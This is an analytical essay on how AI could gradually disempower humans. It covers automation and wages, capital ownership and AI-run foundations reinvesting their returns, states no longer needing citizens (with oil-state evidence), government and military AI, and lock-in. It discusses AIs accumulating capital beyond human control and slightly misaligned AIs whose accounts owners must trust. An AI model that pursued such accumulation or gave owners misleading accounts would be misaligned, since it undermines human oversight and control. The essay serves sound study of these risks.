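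Carlsmith thinks later generations' approval is a poor test of whether a change in values was good. We may be glad that the ancient Greeks did not manage to make us more like them, but nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped us from creating them. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of the change on reflection. Aristotle defended slavery, but if we could have explained to him why it was wrong, he might have agreed that abolition served his own deeper values. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks argument has had little to do with how values change. Even so, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about one generation trying to control what later ones will care about.

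The disagreement is partly about what authority present human values have. Barnett believes they are merely the values we happen to hold, which would make it arbitrary to insist that the future follow them. He points out that people with these values created factory farming. But someone who thinks slavery and factory farming are wrong is already using present values to criticise past and present behaviour, and may reasonably want later generations to be able to continue that criticism. This requires preserving the kind of reasoning that could correct today's opinions, but not the opinions themselves.

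Uncertainty about values may be a reason to wait. One commenter on Barnett's *Quick takes* argued that raising the chance of an excellent future by 2 per cent would matter far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Barnett answered that the same caution would have delayed the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks would have been a mistake. Another participant was less sure, because the people who began the Industrial Revolution did not know, as we do, that it would turn out well overall, and caution might still have been the right attitude for them.

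## Whether owning capital would keep people in control of markets

In the peaceful future that Barnett describes, AIs do most of the work and people live like retirees on income from their land and shares. Several replies to Kulveit and colleagues rely on a similar picture. People would stay in control of markets this way only if income from property gave them the influence they now get from being needed as workers.

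### How wages change as machines take over

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into tiny tasks that differ in complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, people can do all the tasks, and machines can do every task below a certain complexity, a limit that keeps rising. The tasks depend on each other, so an economy that can do unlimited arithmetic still needs somebody to lay bricks.

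Automation can raise or lower wages in this model. When machines take over a task, the economy produces more, and the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. But the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Suppose there are 900 machines and 100 workers, and a machine does a task as well as a worker. If machines can do half the tasks, the 100 workers have to do the other half, so workers are scarce and well paid. If machines can do 90 per cent, the workers only have to do the other 10 per cent, and each of those tasks has as many workers as each automated task has machines. Once machines can do more than 90 per cent, some workers have to compete directly with them, and everyone earns what a machine earns, even though some tasks still require a person.

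In general, workers stop being scarce once K/L is no higher than Φ/(1 − Φ), where K is the amount of capital (machines), L is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent.

Building more machines makes workers scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. As *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out, wages can fall even if machines never learn to do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

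| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grow by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many at first, then the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

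Wages can also grow quickly while the labour share shrinks to almost nothing. With the values from these simulations, and some tasks always left for people, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year if machines take over more than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Slower automation, as in the business-as-usual scenario, keeps growth below that. If machines take over 12 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 12 per cent a year. Workers get much richer, but output grows faster, so their share of income falls towards zero. (Korinek and Suh write that the share rises to one in this case, which seems to be a slip, since it contradicts their own growth rates.) If machines take over 20 per cent a year, wages fall to what a machine earns and stop growing.

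Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will keep growing. He uses "bottleneck work" to mean work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, may still be done entirely by people because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

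The cost of replacing a worker then limits what she can earn. If replacing a nurse for a year takes computing power that could otherwise produce $60,000 worth of goods, no employer will pay her more than $60,000 a year. In Restrepo's basic model, this limit stays the same even if the economy grows a thousandfold. He cites estimates that the world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers together match at most 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, and then the work of ten billion people would be a negligible part of the total.

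Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group will earn at least as much as they did before AGI, which seems to contradict the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model. He reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But in his model, people before AGI produce everything with their labour alone. Real workers also need machines and land, and a zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy to get them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to increase the supply of many of them.

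The two results are compatible. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages at full automation are the same as they would be if machines could do nothing. The collapse is a fall from the high wages people earn before then, when machines are plentiful but can't yet do people's jobs. People who own no machines could therefore be worse off than today, and scarce resources make this more likely. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But they find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people.

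In both models, the labour share falls to zero if AI can do all work and the supply of machines or computing power keeps growing. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Workers would then have lost what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit control over the economy, whatever their wages were.

### What the data show so far

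Present data can't show which of these paths the economy is on. The steady labour share that Kulveit and colleagues report dates from late 2024, too early to show much about the effect of AI agents. Young workers may be the first to feel an effect. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI lost ground, while experienced workers did not.

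Wages can also lag behind output for decades even if new jobs eventually appear. Irwin and colleagues point to the first industrial revolution, when output per worker rose quickly between about 1790 and 1830 but real wages stagnated. Displaced workers eventually found jobs in the new factories. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can recover from such a lag only while some work still requires people. A few years of good or bad wage figures would therefore be weak evidence of where wages will end up.

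### Who would receive the income from machines

These models predict that income will move from work to capital, but they don't determine who will own the capital. Korinek and Suh assume a typical household that owns all of it, so the household gets richer even as its wages collapse. Davidson makes the same assumption in replying to Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that people own the world's capital today and so will receive all income if AIs earn no wages. If AIs do earn wages, these may be very low, for the reason Finnveden gave. If they aren't, governments could tax most of the money and give it to people.

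Davidson expects this income to go to rather few people. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell estimates how unequal incomes could become. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is currently 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would also rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

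But poorer Americans hold most of their wealth in houses, and an old house in Kansas City would be of no use in automated production. Company shares would gain far more, and their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares at all. So even if Davidson is right that people would receive all the income, most people could lose nearly all their influence over markets. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* raises the concern that such a society would become static, with a permanent ruling caste, even if everyone in it were comfortable.

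### Why existing owners might miss the new wealth

Barnett compares people to the landowning aristocracy to defend a peaceful loss of power. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, uses the same comparison to argue that owning capital won't prevent people from losing power. Aristocrats owned most of the capital when industry needed enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to keep their power. But the fastest growth came from factories and railways, and their experience managing farmland gave them no particular skill at choosing industrial investments.

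In theory the aristocrats could have bought a small share of everything. Millidge thinks this is hard even now, because index funds buy established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones. Some new companies also need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the shares.

Owners also find it hard to charge the full value of their property when they don't understand how others will use it. Suppose a field earns 100 a year as farmland but would earn 1,000 as the site of a factory. If the landlord knew this, he could charge nearly 1,000. But he only knows what the field earns as farmland, and his neighbours have fields to let as well, so he asks for 150 and the factory owner keeps 850. Millidge expects independent AIs to accumulate capital in the same way, even if people own everything at the start.

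Small losses in each round of growth would add up for existing owners. If they capture 99 per cent of the wealth in each round, their share halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half. At exactly half, their share would fall below 0.1 per cent after ten rounds, and faster growth would make the rounds shorter.

However, the factory owners were people, and new fortunes have repeatedly displaced old ones without reducing humanity's share of wealth. Trammell expects this turnover to stop once the entrepreneurs are AIs that somebody owns, because the owner of a successful AI founder would keep the profits and leave the AI to her children. Millidge's argument therefore depends on AIs that can keep what they earn, and he concedes there is little economic incentive to build them, since obedient AIs are easier to control. He thinks AIs that keep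 their earnings are more likely to result from mistakes, hostile people or many small increases in autonomy.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* added that aristocrats were individuals, with no single interest in keeping their class in power. Some became industrialists and made a great deal of money. Investors could likewise profit from companies that reduce the human share of the economy, so the example is more encouraging for a person who wants to stay rich than for humanity as a whole.

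David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their financial advice was. The public can invest once a company lists on the stock market, but much of its growth may be over by then. Trammell notes that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Another participant in the discussion replied to Duvenaud that such restrictions would exclude AIs at least as much as people. If so, they would concentrate wealth among a few human investors, an outcome Davidson expects. Duvenaud thought the few AIs inside the most successful companies could still multiply very quickly.

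### How the human share could shrink

Suppose people hold 95 per cent of the world's wealth, and AI-run entities that keep their earnings hold the other 5 per cent. If people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI-run entities' wealth grows by 10 per cent, people still have about 65 per cent of the total after 50 years. Their share drops below half after about 63 years and is only 15 per cent after 100. By then people's wealth has grown more than 130-fold, so they are extremely rich even though they have lost power relative to the AI-run entities.

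The AIs in this example don't have to be better investors than people. If both earn 10 per cent, but people spend half of their returns and the AIs spend nothing, the wealth of each group grows at these same rates. Good AI advisers would therefore not be enough to protect the human share, because people would also have to save as much as the AIs. Some people could easily come close, since a billionaire can live well on a small part of her returns. Trammell expects the people who start out richest and save the most to end up with almost everything in an automated economy. If he is right, humanity as a whole might keep its share of wealth even though most people would have almost none of it.

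Starting the AIs with 5 per cent of all wealth favours the argument, but starting them with a hundredth of that would delay their reaching half of all wealth by only about a century. The right to keep their earnings matters much more. If AIs can own nothing, people hold all wealth for ever, and only its distribution among them changes. A 50 per cent tax on the AIs' income would also be enough to keep people's share at 95 per cent, because the AIs' wealth and people's wealth would then both grow by 5 per cent a year. This assumes people spend the revenue, and their share would rise if they invested it.

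### Owning a company without directing it

People could own every company in the world and still have little say in what companies do. Millidge points out that managers know far more about their business than its investors do, and care more about it. A retired teacher with $100,000 in a fund that holds shares in 500 companies has about $200 in each, so it isn't worth a day of her time to check whether one of them is doing something she would object to. Shareholders can usually prevent the worst abuses by managers but can't do much more.

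AI could narrow this gap or widen it. The teacher could ask an AI to read every company's reports and vote her shares as she would want, which no human adviser would do for $200. But if AI systems also ran the companies, in industries she had never heard of, she would have to trust her AI's account of what those companies were doing, just as the hammer company's board has to trust its AIs. Millidge thinks people may lose practical control long before they lose most of the shares.

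Owners would still influence markets through what they bought. Companies that wanted the teacher to spend her dividends with them would have to make things she liked, even if she understood nothing about how they worked. Her purchases would not influence companies that sold only to other companies, like most of those in Critch and Russell's production web, though a shareholder vote or a law still could.

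### Whether AI could own assets

The law generally treats an AI system as property, so it can't hold land or shares in its own name. But companies and foundations can, and the people in charge of them may follow an AI's advice on everything. A foundation also has no owners. American foundations typically have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but Trammell expects returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than that. If a foundation earned 15 per cent and spent 5, it would grow by 10 per cent a year, as the AI-run entities do in the example. Its human trustees could overrule the AI, but they would have little reason to while the money kept growing. So a rule against AI owning property could be easy to follow without keeping people in charge.

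Davidson sees no reason why competition would push people to let AI own capital. To compete, an owner can tell her AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still own the proceeds. That seems right, and it makes legal ownership by AI less likely. But such an owner has given up directing her capital, and if her AI is slightly misaligned, it may spend her money on things she doesn't value. Davidson would want even a company staffed entirely by AI to have a human owner unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned.

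### Taxes and wider ownership

One proposal is to tax the use of AI. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already charge by the token. If a customer used $1 worth and the tax were 10 per cent, the company would pay the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check the token count. The revenue would go to the country where the customer used the AI, which would help countries that have no AI companies. Irwin and colleagues list models that people run on their own hardware as an unsolved problem.

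Irwin and colleagues would apply a token tax only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This avoids discouraging investment in AI, but it would also exempt much of an economy in which automated companies trade with each other. They intend the tax for a period when people earn less from work but still do most of the consuming. It could then replace some of the revenue that governments now get from wages, but it would do little to stop an AI-run foundation from reinvesting its returns for a hundred years.

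A tax on capital would address the problem more directly. Trammell argues that a global tax, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Investors can avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, so investors put all their new money in the other. If they earn 5 per cent a year, the second country needs about a decade to get twice as much capital as the first. If they earn 100 per cent, as they might in a very fast-growing economy, it needs only a year. Automated factories would also be easier to move than today's, because they would not need skilled workers nearby.

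In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht finds that the debate over Trammell's essay mixes several questions, such as how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. The case for a capital tax could therefore be weaker than the case for expecting a low labour share, and someone could expect the low share without accepting the case for the tax.

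Governments could also give people capital instead of income. Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone a sum they must invest, and letting them spend only the returns. People would then not depend on yearly payments from the state, though they would still depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns. Trammell would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn child. He would also make it easier for small investors to pool their savings and for fast-growing companies to go public.

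These schemes would probably do more to protect people's incomes than their share of the economy. If people in the example spent all their returns, as Davidson's rule would allow, the AI-run entities would own half of everything after about 31 years. To keep up, people would have to reinvest part of their returns or tax the AI entities. They would also find it very hard to recover from a mistake, because they would have no wages to rebuild their savings from. Trammell thinks a family that spent its capital in an automated economy could essentially never get it back. He suggests that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend what they own.

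A national scheme would not help people in countries with little capital to share. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones partly because foreign machines and methods make their underused workers more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. To give everyone in the world a share of the AI economy, rich countries would have to give capital to foreigners who can't vote in their elections.

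## Whether states would still answer to citizens they do not need

Every scheme for sharing the wealth from AI relies on a government that keeps collecting the money and paying it out. Citizens can vote for such a government, but AI could take away much of their implicit control over it. Kulveit and colleagues trace this control to the state's need for people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law as officials and judges.

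### What governments need from people

If AI takes over people's jobs, governments will raise less money from taxes on work and have less reason to keep their citizens productive. Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a fraction of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. Suppose ε is 1. If workers receive 60 per cent of all income, taxes on labour can raise at most 37.5 per cent of GDP. If workers receive 10 per cent, the maximum is about 9 per cent, which is far too little to pay for most modern states.

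Governments could instead tax what people buy, as Irwin and colleagues propose. But if most people live on payments from the state, a tax on their purchases only recovers part of those payments. The state would have to raise the rest of its revenue from AI companies and their owners, and keeping citizens healthy and well educated would do little to increase that revenue.

Governments also depend on their armies and police. If a government treats these forces or their families and hometowns too badly, soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse a particular order. In February 1986, Philippine troops refused to fire on the crowds blocking their way in Manila, and President Marcos fled the country within days. Autonomous weapons would not have the family ties that can make soldiers unwilling to fire on a crowd.

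AI could also help police stop protests before they grow. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But in November 2022, people in several Chinese cities still demonstrated against COVID lockdowns despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks.

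A heavily automated army would still need some people for a while to command and repair the machines, and these people could also refuse orders. But a ruler who needs the loyalty of only a few hundred technicians can pay them very well. He could not afford to pay half a million soldiers that well, so a ruler who depends on them has to take some account of what they and their families want.

The legal system also depends on people's judgment, because no law covers every case. Clerks, police officers and judges have to decide how to apply the law, and Kulveit and colleagues think this keeps the state connected to human values. This discretion also allows bribery and prejudice, which is one reason governments might prefer AI. An AI official, if it stays under control, would not take bribes, build up a following of its own or defy the government on principle, so a reformer and a dictator could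 both want one.

AI systems could also write laws too complicated for people to follow. A woman appealing a cut to her benefits might need one AI to explain the rules, and then find that another had prepared the judgment. A human judge would still sign the judgment and could reject it, but rejecting it would mean working through rules that were not written for human readers.

A state is unlikely to stop needing people for all these purposes at the same time. It might fund itself with taxes from AI companies for years while people still served in its army. Those soldiers could bargain on behalf of everyone else or only for their own higher pay.

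### Why rulers granted rights

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument partly on the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). Tilly argued that European rulers fought each other constantly, and that as war grew more expensive, they needed money, supplies and recruits from subjects who did not want to provide them. Some rulers took these by force, but others had to bargain. Over time, those rulers accepted parliaments, courts and limits on their power in return for taxes and soldiers, though hardly any of them intended to create a democracy.

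*The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) explains why a king might gain from limiting his own power. A merchant who expects the king to raise his taxes again next year can hide his goods or move his business abroad. If the king promises not to raise them and the merchant believes him, the merchant stays and the king collects more. A parliament that can refuse the king makes his promise believable.

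On this account, being needed does not guarantee people rights. Lords needed their serfs and slave owners needed their slaves, but serfs and slaves had few rights because it was very hard for them to leave or withhold their work. Kulveit and colleagues give the more encouraging examples of South Korea and Taiwan, whose autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law. Both became democracies about two generations later. The governments' need for skilled workers may have contributed to this change, but it does not explain why other countries with educated workers remained autocracies.

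Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) puts more weight on the fear of revolution. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can credibly threaten to revolt only occasionally, for example during a recession or after a lost war. Suppose the threat is credible in one year out of ten. The elite could promise benefits worth 100 a year, but it would have no reason to pay in the nine quiet years, so the poor should expect only about 10 a year on average. That may not be enough to prevent a revolt. If the elite gives them the vote, the poor can vote themselves benefits in the quiet years too.

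In Tilly's account, people have leverage over rulers because they are useful, while Acemoglu and Robinson think it is enough that they are dangerous. A mostly unemployed population might be useless to its rulers but still very dangerous, so mass unemployment alone would not remove this source of influence, though automated police and soldiers might. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the elite can't take the vote back once it has granted it, so their model can explain why people got the vote but can't be used to predict whether they would keep it if rulers stopped fearing a revolt.

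Competition between states could affect which rights survive. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2024) argues that this competition pushes states towards whatever internal structure works best with the technology of the time. *Institutional Selection in International Relations* (Spruyt, 1994) gives an older example, in which sovereign states with fixed territories had an advantage over rival forms of government partly because they could, for example, standardise weights and measures. This made their economies more efficient and left them better able to wage war.

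If mass armies and factories favoured states that educated their people and gave them a say, AI might favour states that do neither. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that automated labour could become the source of economic competitiveness, and that states would compete for it for their own security, even if they did not want to dominate others. *Technological Change and the International System* offers some historical support, reporting that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Governments might therefore automate faster in a world of many rivals than in one with a single dominant power.

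However, *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether war made rulers demand more from their subjects. It argues that leaders try to get as many resources as they can whether or not they face foreign competition, because they also have rivals at home. If this is right, a lasting peace between the great powers would not remove the temptation to replace citizens with AI.

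### What happened in oil states

Rentier states are the closest thing to a natural test of what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) examined whether a country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, predicted how democratic its government was five years later, scored from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Because oil states differ from others in many ways, he adjusted for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, the country's earlier score and the year.

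Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic. Ross estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points on a measure of democracy. The effect was much larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, it would lose 0.93 points if average income was $800 a year, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect to oil. Exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits the theory well, since farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

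Ross had less success in explaining why oil had this effect. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on goods, incomes and profits were more democratic, but adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have their effect. Oil states spent more on their armed forces, but adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by only 6 per cent, in a smaller set of data. Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes there had led to revolts but found little evidence that taxation had ever led people to demand accountable government.

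These results only weakly support the idea that taxing workers keeps governments accountable. Ross's measure of taxation includes taxes on company profits, so it can't show whether a government that taxed AI companies would behave differently from one that taxed workers.

Comparisons between countries can also mislead, because a country like Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by comparing countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Ross had already mentioned in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used a similar method.

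Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. No country produced as much as $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also took most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms and began to receive the money themselves.

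Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own data and found that autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The difference remained when they compared each country with its own past. Haber and Menaldo had also concluded that oil and minerals were harmless in 45 of 53 countries because most had become more democratic. Andersen and Ross criticised this reasoning, pointing out that countries without oil had become more democratic too, and by a larger amount.

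Lall, who reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's study in 2017 with a better method for handling missing data, also found that oil had held back democracy after the nationalisations. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by Thad Dunning finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there with oil were more likely to become democracies. So oil money seems to have helped many autocracies survive since about 1980, but rulers use it in ways that vary too much for the money alone to determine whether an autocracy survives.

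### Whether democracy could outlast the need for citizens

Most people who worry about AI and democracy live in democracies, for which the evidence from oil is more reassuring. Wiens and colleagues studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006 and found that autocracies that came to depend more on oil and other resources became less likely to democratize. But greater dependence had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived.

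Norway, the best-known example, had been a democracy for decades when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. Wiens and colleagues argue that in countries like Norway, Canada and Britain, citizens could already monitor how the government spent its money and stop it from dismantling the institutions that held it to account. Democracies that develop advanced AI would likewise start with elections, courts and a free press.

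The United States provides a smaller test. In 1971 it lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, largely because young men were being sent to Vietnam and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. It ended conscription two years later, but eighteen-year-olds kept the vote.

But the government still needed those teenagers as future workers, taxpayers and army volunteers. Norway still needs its people too, because oil provides less than a third of government revenue and Norwegians staff the ministries, courts and police. Even the Gulf monarchies need guards and clerks, though they can hire many of them abroad. No government has ever run without people, so we don't know whether democratic institutions would survive under one that did.

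Wiens and colleagues also classify every country as either a democracy or an autocracy. This makes sense for their purpose, but a country where elections continued but decided less and less would still count as a surviving democracy. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of decline in the milder version of their scenario.

In another way, AI may be less dangerous than oil. Oil seems to have strengthened autocrats only after governments took control of the profits. The profits from AI would go first to private companies, many of them foreign, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government would become independent of its citizens only if it owned these companies or taxed them heavily. But most plans for sharing the wealth require heavy taxes, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution only moves the problem to the state.

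Until then, governments might answer to the AI companies instead. Unlike an oil field, a company's next data centre can be in another country. As Irwin and colleagues note, multinational companies already avoid tax by transferring their software and patents to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. By the logic of the king and the merchant, a government that relied on such companies would have to make them believable promises. The companies would then have the leverage that taxpayers used to have, and citizens would keep only the influence that the companies or the constitution left them.

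Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should introduce taxes on AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Their claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. But Norway's experience suggests that the order of events matters. Citizens can presumably win a right to a share of AI profits more easily while the government still needs something from them.

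### How governments use AI so far

Governments have used automated systems in administration for years, and these can do serious harm even while people are nominally in charge. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. Journalists, members of parliament and the families themselves exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Citizens could still hold ministers accountable for the mistake, although voters returned the same prime minister two months later.

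In September 2025, Albania's prime minister gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and said it would free government contracts from corruption. His promise reflects the appeal of incorruptible officials that Kulveit and colleagues described. But we can learn little from the title about who makes the decisions, and the people who choose Diella's instructions could still favour particular companies.

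AI has begun to write laws as well. In November 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted a rule about stolen water meters that ChatGPT had written at a councillor's request. He told his colleagues only after they had passed it unanimously. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates, an oil-rich autocracy, announced plans to use AI to draft new laws and suggest changes to old ones. The councillors could read a short rule about water meters and vote against it, but they would find it much harder to do the same with a thousand pages of connected amendments.

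The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require human oversight of AI systems that assess claims for public benefits or help judges interpret the law. This should help if the person overseeing the system understands the case and has time to disagree. An official who has to approve 400 decisions a day would satisfy the wording of such a rule but be no better placed than the hammer company's board. Requiring politicians to disclose when AI has written a bill would be a sensible first step, but it would not make the bill easier to understand.

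The AI Act exempts military and national security uses, where governments have some of the strongest reasons to automate. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how the American military plans to use AI to analyse information from every branch of its forces and speed up commanders' decisions. Its 2022 strategy for this also covers the command of nuclear weapons. Defence contractors have built systems that assign tasks to drones and propose targets, and several have partnered with leading AI companies. Under these plans people would still give the orders, but more of the information they act on would come from AI.

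Fujimoto and Benz discuss proposals to ban weapons that act without human involvement, agree on how much autonomy a weapon may have, and make governments more open about what they are building. A ban could preserve someone's ability to refuse an order. But one operator supervising fifty drones may replace a hundred soldiers, any of whom might have refused, and the government can choose that operator for his loyalty.

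Such agreements would also be hard to enforce. Under a Cold War treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons given off by a Soviet missile's warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz say nobody has a comparable test for AI. A drone that needs human permission to fire may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Arms control also exists mainly to protect states from each other, so a government could keep every promise to its rivals and still use its drones against its own citizens.

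## What could make the loss permanent

Citizens who lose their influence over the state sometimes get it back. Spain was a dictatorship for 36 years, but it held free elections within two years of General Franco's death in 1975. If people could always recover, the loss of human influence might be terrible but would not be existential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore define permanent disempowerment as losing both influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. They add that delegating decisions to AI is not enough to meet this definition, since people may still be able to take those decisions back.

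### Costly, long-lasting and permanent

A change that is hard to reverse need not be permanent, even if it lasts for centuries. Sweden drove on the left for over two hundred years, then switched to the right in September 1967. The switch took four years to prepare and required new buses, traffic lights and road signs. The government could have ordered it at any time, but had held off mainly because of the expense and because voters preferred to keep driving on the left.

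Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance each year of regaining their influence. The chance that they are still without it after t years is 0.99^t, which is 37 per cent after 100 years but only 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Such a regime could easily outlive everyone who saw it begin, yet it would almost certainly end. To last for a million years, a regime needs a yearly chance of reversal very close to zero:

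| Yearly chance of reversal | Still in place after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

The loss can be permanent even if people have a real chance of reversing it at first, as long as that chance keeps falling. If the chance starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years, people have only about a 14 per cent chance of ever recovering their influence, and three quarters of that chance comes in the first 20 years. So how hard recovery is at first matters less than whether it keeps getting harder.

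It might get harder because people use the influence they have to protect the rest. Voters with a say in government can vote for independent courts and good schools, for example, which help them keep their say. A simple equation shows how this could produce a point of no return. Let x be human influence, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and suppose that it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4)

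This is only an illustration. Nobody has measured human influence on such a scale, and the 0.4 is arbitrary. Influence grows back towards 1 when x is above 0.4 and shrinks towards 0 when x is below it. So influence recovers without help if something pushes it down to 0.5, but falls to zero if the push is slightly larger, to 0.35.

Better AI could also raise the threshold. If it rose from 0.4 to 0.6, a society where human influence was at 0.5 would go from recovering to declining, even though nobody had reduced that influence. Falling below the threshold would not immediately make the loss permanent. With the threshold at 0.4, anything that raised influence from 0.35 to 0.45 would start a recovery. But the closer influence gets to zero, the larger the increase needed, and the fewer people are able to bring it about.

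### Locking in values on purpose

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values or goals, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. This is the best-developed argument that a society could last almost for ever, and it concerns a society that somebody sets up deliberately.

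Regimes have often ended because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him, and the new king helped dismantle the dictatorship. An AI does not age, and its operators can copy it exactly, so a regime run by AI could do without successors.

Computers can also store values more reliably than people can. A tradition changes a little whenever someone passes it on. Digital files suffer errors too, but a computer can correct them by comparing copies. Suppose it keeps three copies of a file, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of an error at any particular point. If the computer adopts whatever at least two copies agree on every year, an error survives only if two copies go wrong at the same point in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion, and more copies would reduce it further.

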